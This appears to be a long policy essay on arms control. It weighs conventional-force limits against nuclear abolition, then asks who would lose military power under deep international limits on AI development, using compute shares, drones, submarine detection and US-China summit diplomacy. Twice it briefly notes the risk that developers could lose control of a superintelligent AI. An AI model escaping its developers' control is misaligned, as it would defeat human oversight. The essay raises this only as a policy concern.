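The treaty did not adapt well to political change. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its former members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO governments refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left the treaty in November 2023. NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

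A 2010 attempt to rescue the treaty failed. *Toward Deeper Reductions in U.S. and Russian Nuclear Weapons* (Zenko, 2010) reports that American officials proposed three principles for new talks: openness about forces and exercises, matching restraints on the treaty's northern and southern flanks, and the consent of any country hosting foreign troops. The third was awkward for Moscow because Georgia did not consent to the Russian troops on its territory.

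Counting worked for tanks because they are large, hard to hide and roughly comparable with one another. An inspector can walk through a barracks and check the number of tanks against a declaration. Destroying a tank also removes a capability that takes time and money to replace.

Precision strike is harder to limit this way. Gormley reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, an aircraft with guided bombs could attack two targets in one flight, while aircraft with unguided bombs needed six flights to attack one. If a treaty cut an air force from 100 aircraft to 50, and the air force then switched from unguided to guided bombs, the number of targets it could attack with one flight per aircraft would rise from about 17 to 100.

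The upgrade can be small and cheap. The JDAM, for example, is an American kit that bolts onto an ordinary bomb and steers it by satellite navigation. Inspectors could count the kits under a treaty, but kits are much easier to hide than aircraft.

Sensors and communications are even harder to limit, because civilians use the same equipment. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon leased eight times as much commercial satellite capacity for its campaign in Afghanistan as it had for the 1991 Gulf War, although it deployed only a tenth as many troops. A cap on satellites would have to cover companies that also carry television and telephone calls. Targeting software is harder to limit than satellites, because copying it takes seconds and showing it to inspectors would help them defeat it. Governments could limit the size of exercises, but pilots could still train in simulators.

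Acton thought in 2011 that the key question was whether the United States and China could agree that rough equality in the western Pacific served both their interests. If they could not, he expected a costly arms race, after which the loser might rely more on nuclear weapons. A treaty between them would also have to specify which forces count. A ceiling on forces already in the region would favour China in a short war, but it would favour the United States in a long one, because an American carrier in San Diego could arrive within weeks.

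The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a similar attempt. It limited American, British and Japanese battleships to a ratio of 5:5:3, and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. The navies then competed in cruisers, which the ratio did not cover, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty saved money for more than a decade, but an agreement that short would not protect a country that had given up a permanent means of defence.

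### Limiting the weapons that threaten nuclear forces

Russia and the United States could leave most conventional forces alone and limit only the weapons that might destroy a nuclear arsenal. New START did this for one kind of weapon, the long-range ballistic missile with a conventional warhead. Zenko explains that each such warhead counted towards the same limit of 1,550 as a nuclear one. If the US Navy had deployed its 24 conventional Trident missiles with four warheads each, the United States would have had to give up 96 nuclear warheads, about 6 per cent of its allowance.

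The rule was easy to verify because inspectors did not need to know which warheads were nuclear. It also discouraged a surprise build-up. But it did not cover Tomahawks or other conventional cruise missiles, and American officials said it would not cover hypersonic gliders. It lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) estimates that without limits the two countries could deploy hundreds more nuclear weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

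Gormley suggested extending the rule to hypersonic weapons, which could in theory carry nuclear warheads. At zero, there would be no nuclear allowance to count them against, so the rule would become a ban. Gormley also wanted governments to reconsider Reagan's 1986 proposal to eliminate ballistic missiles. Eliminating them would remove the fastest conventional weapons but leave the bombers and cruise missiles that the United States already has in large numbers.

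To deal with cruise missiles, Gormley proposed keeping the Navy's four Tomahawk-carrying submarines more than 200 nautical miles from any coast. If their missiles could fly 2,500 kilometres, as he assumed, they could still reach nine of the 14 areas where Russia based its long-range nuclear forces. The other five held 99 mobile missiles and 68 large silo-based missiles with ten warheads each, together 57 per cent of Russia's land-based missile force.

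That would be a real gain for Russia, but Moscow could not verify compliance, because proving that a submarine was outside the line would mean revealing where it was. The limit would also leave out surface ships, bombers and the Navy's other submarines, many of which carry Tomahawks.

Gormley thought explaining the weaknesses of existing American weapons would do little to reassure Russia, because Russian planners worried about future weapons. He cited Linton Brooks, a former American arms negotiator, who recalled a senior Russian official worrying that American special forces might blow up missile silos. Brooks called such fears fanciful. They look less fanciful since Ukraine hit Russian bombers with smuggled drones in 2025. A treaty that counted missiles would not have covered those drones.

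Russia could reduce some of the danger without anyone's agreement. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that making an attack seem futile may become more valuable as threats of nuclear retaliation lose force. Russia could, for instance, build shelters for its bombers or guard the roads near their bases. These measures would make a small arsenal safer but would not protect Russia's cities and factories once that arsenal was gone.

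Besides restricting some precision weapons, Acton wanted the United States and Russia to phase out missiles with multiple warheads, which are tempting targets because one hit destroys several warheads. He also wanted more openness about factories that could build new ones. For missile defence, he preferred informal confidence-building to a treaty, with American defences sized to deal with Iran and North Korea. He expected China to resist openness because information about its forces could help an attacker find them.

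Missile defence has the strongest precedent for formal limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Gormley proposed a new treaty capping the interceptors most useful against long-range missiles. Inspectors could count those in silos, but American warships use the same launch tubes for interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, so inspectors would have to look inside the tubes.

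Less ambitious forms of co-operation have failed. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing missile warnings, but disputes over law and taxes kept it from opening. A NATO-Russia scheme for exchanging air traffic data passed its tests in July 2008, but the parties suspended it the next month, when Russia went to war with Georgia.

American and Russian officials also disagreed about what the defences were for. Zenko quotes Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, who thought Iran would need at least 20 years to build a missile that could reach Europe. American intelligence thought Iran was advancing faster than expected. If Rogozin was right, Russia had reason to suspect that the interceptors were meant to stop its own missiles.

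A cap would be harder to negotiate now. Gormley wrote that interceptors in space worried Russia most and that deploying them would be foolhardy, but the plan for Golden Dome includes them. The United States would have to abandon much of that project, and American voters might struggle to see why their country should stay exposed to nuclear attack to reassure Russia.

### Promising not to intervene

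Perkovich and Acton suggested limiting the use of American forces rather than their size. The United States would stop intervening alone or with a few allies, and would follow international law as other major powers understood it. In practice, that would usually mean seeking approval from the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. Perkovich and Acton did not expect Washington to ignore atrocities, and they thought many nuclear cuts could go ahead before it promised this restraint.

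The United States could promise to use force only with the Security Council's approval. It could then keep all its weapons and would have no secrets to show inspectors. But most of this promise is already in the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Council's approval, and NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999 without that approval. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. The campaign ended with the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Moscow complained that NATO had gone far beyond its mandate, so even a promise to act only with the Council's approval might not reassure it.

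The attacks on Iran have made the pledge less credible. In June 2025 American and Iranian negotiators were preparing for a sixth round of nuclear talks when Israel attacked. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and American bombers struck two days later. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026. Neither campaign had the Security Council's approval, and each coalition had only two members.

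Defenders of US policy can reply that these were attacks on a nuclear programme, and that a world without nuclear weapons would need someone willing to carry out such attacks. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are governments, had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel struck. But the ban on nuclear weapons would be weaker if Russia or China could veto action against a state that cheated, and both would still have to fear American intervention if the United States could act without them.

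In *On Order, Stability, and Nuclear Abolition*, Roberts imagines a state that openly displays its bombs after everyone else has disarmed, and asks whether conventional forces could defeat it quickly enough to save the millions who might die in a longer war. If the American military is the only one that could, limiting it would make abolition more dangerous.

A pledge not to attack would be more believable if Russia and China made it too, since Ukraine and Taiwan have at least as much reason to want one. But Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine had no way to enforce that promise after giving up its warheads. The commitment problem is most severe for pledges of this kind because a government can break them simply by ordering an attack.

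### Settling disputes first

Military superiority matters less between countries with nothing to fight about. Canada could not stop an American invasion, and for most of the past century it has not built its defence policy around the possibility. If the United States had relations that good with Russia and China, the conventional imbalance might no longer be a reason for them to refuse nuclear zero.

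Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, argue that preventing nuclear war requires more attention to politics than to the number or quality of weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) writes that supporters of disarmament have long been divided between those who focus on the weapons and those who focus on why leaders want them.

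South Africa is the best precedent for settling political conflicts before disarming. It built six nuclear bombs while fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, then dismantled them after a 1988 settlement provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola. The end of apartheid also mattered, because the white government was preparing to give up power and wanted to end the country's isolation. But South Africa had no stronger neighbour to fear once the Cubans had gone, whereas Russia and China would still face the United States' stronger conventional forces after a political settlement.

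Roberts listed the political conditions that Perkovich and Acton had set for abolition. These included lasting arrangements over Kashmir, Taiwan and Palestine, and a Russia willing to settle disputes with its neighbours on terms those neighbours could accept. Russia and China would have to feel safe from American conventional attack. America's allies would have to trust that American conventional forces could defend them quickly and decisively.

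Those last two conditions are hard to meet together. An American force strong enough to reassure Taiwan or Estonia could also strike targets in China or Russia. Short-range defensive weapons would help, because anti-ship missiles on Taiwan can sink an invasion fleet without threatening Beijing. But Taiwan and Estonia are small and would still depend on reinforcements from far away.

Roberts concluded that the conditions were not "in any way proximate", noting that governments had been trying to build collective security for about a century without much success. Events since then support him. In 2008 Perkovich and Acton saw some cause for optimism over Kashmir and Taiwan, and thought Russia's tensions with its neighbours would be easier to resolve than either dispute. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, India and Pakistan have fought again, and China has put more military pressure on Taiwan.

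Making disarmament wait until disputes are settled also lets any party to a dispute block it. A Russian government that wanted to keep its nuclear weapons would only have to prolong one border conflict.

### Stopping at low numbers

The United States and Russia could also cut their arsenals deeply but stop before zero. States with weaker conventional forces would keep some nuclear weapons to offset the imbalance, so nobody would have to solve the problem of conventional dominance after abolition. One reader of an early draft by Perkovich and Acton wanted them to stress the value of a world in which each country kept a few tens of weapons hidden as a last resort. Perkovich and Acton agreed that the difficulty of reaching zero was no reason to refuse such cuts.

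History offers some support. In a separate study based partly on interviews in Russia and the United States, Acton (2011) argued that deep cuts were much less problematic than people commonly thought. He pointed to the small arsenals that the United States and the Soviet Union had early in the Cold War, and that Britain, France and China had relied on for decades. But those countries did not have to protect their weapons against thousands of precise conventional missiles.

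Roberts warned that cutting nuclear arsenals to low numbers would not produce stability by itself. Russia and China would worry more about American conventional forces as their own arsenals shrank, and China might be tempted to build up to American and Russian levels. An article shared by the Rising Powers Initiative sets three conditions for deep cuts: China, India and Pakistan would have to stop building up their arms, nuclear forces would have to remain survivable, and the cuts would have to avoid worsening existing conventional imbalances. China's nuclear build-up has made the first condition harder to meet.

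Low numbers of nuclear weapons would work best combined with limits on precision strike and missile defence. Inspectors would also have an easier job than at zero, because twenty hidden warheads would matter little if every major power had 300, but could be decisive if everyone else had none.

The table compares the remedies by the danger each one addresses.

| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Can inspectors verify it? | Who must concede most |
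|---|---|---|---|
| General and complete disarmament | Dominance after zero | Only with access to every military site and arms factory | The states with the largest forces |
| Ceilings on conventional forces | Dominance after zero | Yes for tanks and ships, no for software or training | The United States overall, China near Taiwan |
| Limits on precision strike and missile defence | Attack on a small arsenal | Yes for silos, poorly for submarines and cruise missiles | The United States |
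| Pledge not to intervene | Coercion after zero | Only once someone has broken it | The United States |
| Settling disputes | The motive for coercion or attack | Troop withdrawals yes, intentions no | Every party to each dispute |
| Stopping at low numbers | Loss of the nuclear offset | Mostly, since small violations matter less | The United States and Russia |

An agreement on low numbers of nuclear weapons is more realistic than one on zero, because the limits that inspectors can check best mainly protect small arsenals. The dangers that would remain after zero depend more on software, training and intentions, which are harder to inspect.

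Most of these remedies would require Washington to give up a military advantage, and it would want something in return. An obvious concession would be for Russia to reduce its lead in short-range nuclear weapons. Zenko put that lead at about 2,000 deployed weapons to 400 in 2010, and proposed limiting each country to 1,000 deployed nuclear weapons of all ranges. That would have halved the American force and cut Russia's by more than two-thirds. Moscow might have accepted such unequal cuts in exchange for limits on American precision missiles, much as it accepted unequal cuts in tanks in 1990. But the Obama administration insisted on keeping NATO's conventional force levels separate from cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, so the two sides never tried that bargain.

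## Who would lose military power if AI development were limited?

An agreement to limit artificial intelligence could meet the same objection as nuclear zero, because it might leave one side weaker than it would be without the agreement. Deep AI restraint means an agreement between leading states to stop or tightly cap the development of the most capable AI systems. For example, governments might forbid companies to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Armed forces would keep the AI they already had, including the software in their drones, unless the agreement required them to give it up.

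As in the worked example on nuclear zero, a state should accept a limit on AI development if the danger it avoids is at least as large as the power it gives up, but the dangers are different. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a rival could use superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to dominate other countries, that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and that the developers of superintelligence could lose control of it.

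Nuclear zero would take away weapons that a state already has, while a limit on AI would mostly take away power that it hopes to gain. If Perkovich and Acton are right about loss aversion, governments should find hoped-for power easier to give up. But each government would judge the limit against its own forecast, and the forecasts could be incompatible. Suppose that if AI development continues, the United States expects to get 65 percent of the power in dispute and China expects to get 55 percent. An agreement that gave each of them 50 percent would look like a loss to both, although their forecasts add up to 120 percent and cannot both be right.

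### Offsets, multipliers and frozen leads

A limit on AI could deprive a state of a way to make up for its other military weaknesses, as nuclear abolition would deprive Russia of its nuclear weapons. It could also hold back a state that is already stronger, if AI would have made its ships and aircraft more effective. Or it could freeze an existing lead in AI, which would help the leader if its rival was about to catch up and hurt the leader if its lead was about to grow.

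The table illustrates these effects with hypothetical numbers. Each row shows one state's share of the 100 in dispute, and its rival's share changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Effect of the limit | Share if AI development continues | Share under the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state loses an offset | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Stronger state loses a multiplier | 75 | 65 | −10 |
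| AI leader keeps a lead it was about to lose | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| AI leader keeps a lead that was about to grow | 70 | 60 | −10 |

One agreement could have several of these effects on the same country.

### American computers and Chinese factories

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, and that China has about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself.

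Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at only about 5 per cent at the end of 2025, because it leaves out smuggled chips and foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because so little is known about the country's data centres.

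China has the advantage in industry. Its factories produce far more than America's, and its shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial ships. DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

| Share of world total | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of large AI computing clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI computing power delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |
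| Manufacturing output | About 17% | About 28% | 2023 |
| Commercial shipbuilding, by tonnage | About 0.1% | More than 50% | 2024 |

Commercial shipbuilding figures exaggerate China's naval advantage, since the United States builds few merchant ships but many large warships, and computing power figures exaggerate America's lead in AI. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, put the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. These comparisons cover only released models. The real gap could be smaller or larger, according to an assessment quoted by The Cipher Brief.

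### Would the United States refuse?

American planners have treated AI as a way to offset rivals' military advances for more than a decade. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a "third offset strategy", which relied on robots, autonomous weapons and AI to counter Chinese and Russian progress in precision missiles. The Pentagon counted Eisenhower's nuclear weapons and the guided weapons of the 1970s as the first two offsets.

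The case for an offset near China has since become stronger. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Its missiles and aircraft could strike targets up to 2,000 nautical miles away. A contributor to NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* argues that deterrence now depends largely on a technological edge that the United States is in danger of losing.

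An official who believed that AI was the main American advantage over China might react to deep limits on AI as Thatcher reacted to Reykjavik. The United States cannot match China's shipyards within a few years, so it would give up its advantage while China kept its own. This is an inference from the nuclear case, and Washington has not given it as a reason to refuse limits on AI. Elsewhere, American forces are already the strongest and AI would make them stronger, so losing it would be another reason to refuse.

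It is less clear that AI would favour the United States in a war with China. ScienceBlog describes a RAND Corporation study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. The study uses a model from the First World War, now known as Lanchester's square law, for battles in which every weapon can fire at any opponent:

Fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

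If one side has three times as many drones, the other side's drones must each be nine times as effective to match them (Burdette, 2026). AI that lets thousands of cheap drones operate without human pilots could therefore benefit China, which can build more of them. The same study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the US military to use AI to take advantage of mass and deception.

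Limiting AI would then deprive China of a force multiplier only if the limit covered drone software. A program that steers a drone towards a tank needs far less computing power than the most capable AI models. Capping only those models might let China keep improving its drones while the United States gave up the kind of AI in which it leads.

How much military power each country lost would also depend on what was capped. If governments banned the training of more capable models, American data centres could still run existing ones. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so it could run many more copies at once to study satellite images or search for weaknesses in enemy software. A cap on total computing power would take away that advantage as well.

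A freeze could even suit Washington if China would otherwise catch up. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2023, but China is still far behind in chip production. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing power will rise from 11 to 15 per cent by 2031.

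Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Officials who expect the lead to grow have little military reason to freeze it. But that lead depends on Taiwan, where one company makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips just when the United States most needed its AI advantage.

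### China's hope of overtaking

Chinese strategists call the use of AI throughout the armed forces "intelligentization". China believes this will bring the next revolution in warfare, according to the Pentagon, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities. The most ambitious goal of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is to equal or surpass the US military by the middle of the century.

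Some Chinese officers think a weaker military has its best chance to get ahead when technology changes. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve". A limit on AI would remove that opportunity. On this view, AI is an offset for China too, and Beijing would have the same kind of reason as Washington to refuse a limit.

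It is hard to tell how widely Chinese leaders share Liu's hope. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found similar talk of "leapfrog development" among military theorists but noted that the theorists' writings were not authoritative. The PLA scholar Wang Ronghui accepts that AI makes fighting more efficient but thinks winning still takes human initiative and creativity, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026).

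China might also be able to continue much of its intelligentization under a cap. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) lists Chinese investment in AI for drones, intelligence analysis, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. The PLA could pursue all of these with existing models, and might gain more from integrating them into its ships and headquarters than from a better model. China would then lose less military power under strict limits on AI development than one would expect from its military slogans.

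In return, China would no longer have to fear American AI pulling further ahead, and it would keep its factories and its strong position near Taiwan. If Beijing expects the gap in computing power to widen, a cap seems to benefit China at the expense of the United States.

Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of serious strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who think this way would not give up much to stop an American breakthrough, because they do not expect one.

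A freeze on AI development would resemble the 1946 American plan for controlling nuclear weapons more closely than it would resemble nuclear zero. Stalin refused that plan because he had no bomb yet. China could likewise object to a freeze that left the United States ahead, especially since it already condemns American restrictions on technology exports as an attempt to hold back its development. But China is far closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946, so a freeze would leave it much less exposed.

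### Could AI expose nuclear arsenals?

Limiting AI development would also protect the nuclear arsenals that weaker states rely on if AI could otherwise find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, AI Frontiers' reply to their critics, adds that a state that alone had superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

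A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why finding the last few weapons matters so much. It gives the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

Smallest prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys every enemy weapon, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of mounting the strike. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify the strike. At 90 per cent it would have to be worth 122, and at 99 per cent only 20.

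Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will make an attacker nearly certain of escaping nuclear retaliation. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In their view, a state could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or intercepting any surviving missiles. They think AI could help with each of these, but the defender would have time to respond.

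AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. But the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of sea, and underwater drones have limited range and endurance. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

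Mobile launchers may be more vulnerable, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search them quickly and narrow down where each launcher might be. The defender could cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that many such measures are simple, so a country could protect its arsenal without matching its rival's AI.

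Winter-Levy says a missile defence system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only if its developers had good data on enemy decoys, which Russia and China could spoil by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. Those might delay a launch order long enough for an attacker to find more weapons, but nobody could test such an attack on the real network without risking a war.

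Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks cost has been the main obstacle to countering a rival's nuclear forces, and that AI could largely remove it. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival would still pay the old prices for each new missile.

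Pimpale's figures don't fully support a fall in costs to a tenth of their present level. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they are now. For them to fall to a tenth, hardware production would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper, because it includes engineering work and overpriced components, but he does not show that its cost could fall that far.

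He also imagines the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile costs $1 million. If the price fell only tenfold, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the defender would usually need several interceptors for each warhead.

AI could make military forces easier to hide as well as easier to find. RAND scholar Edward Geist expects it to improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Mazarr adds that superintelligence would arrive through many small steps and in some fields before others, so there would be no single moment when one country could disarm another.

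The sceptics have the better case if AI improves gradually, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous periods in which one side's AI improved before the other could adapt. A rival would see new satellites or ocean sensors, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at analysing existing data.

Fear of such a breakthrough could be harmful even if none came. A government that doubted its arsenal would survive might build more warheads or let junior officers launch them. Winter-Levy warns that such steps make accidents more likely. Deep AI restraint could therefore make both sides safer even if the sceptics are right about the technology.

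### Why would the leader agree?

If AI could defeat nuclear arsenals, the leading country would lose the most from a limit on AI development, and weaker states would gain the most. Pimpale concludes that the leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty that helps only the country behind. Hendrycks and colleagues also think mutual restraint is implausible, because armed forces want the abilities that make advanced AI dangerous, such as hacking. They expect states to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate through AI. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

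Pimpale's conclusion is too strong, because the leader could also lose control of its own AI, and fear of its lead could push a rival towards war. The United States could also lose more than Russia or China if submarines became easy to find, because it has no mobile land-based launchers and its submarines carry more than half of its deployed warheads. If American officials thought China might be the first to develop this ability, they would have a strong reason to accept limits on AI.

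The value of winning the AI race also depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's but still cannot force it to give way on matters it cares about. If nuclear weapons would similarly restrain a country with superintelligence, the leading country would give up less by accepting a limit on AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes much of the danger in the race to the belief that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

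### Russia has little AI to give up

Russia is far behind in advanced AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows from Epoch's database of notable models that in August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the leading models. The database does not cover every military program, but a large Russian effort would need chips that sanctions make hard to buy.

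In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. Russia has little prospect of leading, so it would lose much less from deep limits on AI than the United States or China would. Such limits would also help protect the nuclear weapons Russia relies on to offset American conventional power. If the analogy with nuclear zero holds, Russia should welcome limits on AI for the same reason it refuses to disarm. No Russian official appears to have made this argument.

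Russia might benefit from AI limits without accepting any itself, because a cap on the most capable American and Chinese systems would make American AI less of a threat to Russian missiles. But Russia would probably resist a treaty that covered battlefield software. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was using attack drones that could find targets on their own, and Russia needs such weapons more than it needs more capable chatbots.

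A freeze on AI development would protect Russia only if existing AI cannot find its launchers. Moscow could not check this, because American intelligence agencies would keep any such ability secret.

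## Would AI limits have to be negotiated together with other weapons?

A government that expects an AI limit to weaken it militarily may ask for something in return, such as limits on its rival's missiles. Such linkage, where agreement on one kind of weapon or technology depends on terms about another, could make an AI agreement between the United States and China possible, or prevent one that both would otherwise have signed.

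### When linkage helps and when it gets in the way

Suppose an AI limit would leave China 10 units better off and the United States 5 worse off, while a limit on Chinese missiles near Taiwan would leave the United States 10 better off and China 5 worse off. Each country would reject the limit that hurt it if that limit were negotiated alone. Accepting both would leave each country 5 units better off.

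Now suppose the AI limit alone is worth 5 each to the United States and China. China then insists that the United States also remove its missiles from Asia, which would be a gain of 6 for China and a loss of 8 for the United States. The United States would lose 3 overall from the package and refuse it, so neither country would get the AI limit that both wanted.

Adding topics also gives negotiators more chances to fail. If they have an 80 per cent chance of settling each of four topics and need all four, their chance of success is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

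At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev insisted on linking nuclear cuts to limits on missile defence. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, which cleared the way for the INF Treaty that December.

### What have governments said?

The first AI agreement between American and Chinese leaders set no conditions on other weapons, and neither country had to give up any warheads or computer chips. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls the agreement modest and treats it as a starting point.

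Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for AI safety, while military and trade talks continued (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

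In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This condition concerns relative strength in AI alone, and taken literally it is mild, since the United States is ahead. Trump was less accommodating on 19 November, when he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

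Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

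The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

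Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). There is no public sign that the leaders made it depend on other issues, though their talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of American farm products, and they discussed nuclear risks with Putin in the same city. Neither military gives up much by promising to keep a human involved, so neither side had much reason to ask for compensation.

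China's most detailed official text is still the November 2025 white paper on arms control, in which the State Council Information Office lists military AI alongside missile defence, space and cyberspace as changing the balance between attack and defence. The Office calls for human control of all relevant weapons and an international framework based on broad consensus. It also promises that China will not join an AI arms race, but reserves the right to modernise its forces in line with "global military revolution trends".

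None of these AI passages includes a request for cuts in American ships or missiles. China complains about access to technology. It opposes "the use of export controls as a tool for decoupling" and wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". Beijing is therefore more likely to link AI limits to chips than to aircraft carriers, if it links them to anything.

### Chips as a bargaining issue

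The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20. RANE (2025), a risk analysis firm, expected this decision to encourage China to ask for more, because it suggested that Washington would trade away controls. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that China was already pressing for access to the advanced memory chips needed to make AI chips.

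Washington then lifted its ban on Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip in January 2026, subject to a 25 per cent export tax, but China was slow to buy it. A commentary in The Washington Times that May cited testimony from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that no sales had been finalised and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. Stan found that the licensed chips were still not selling in September. The United States tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen summit.

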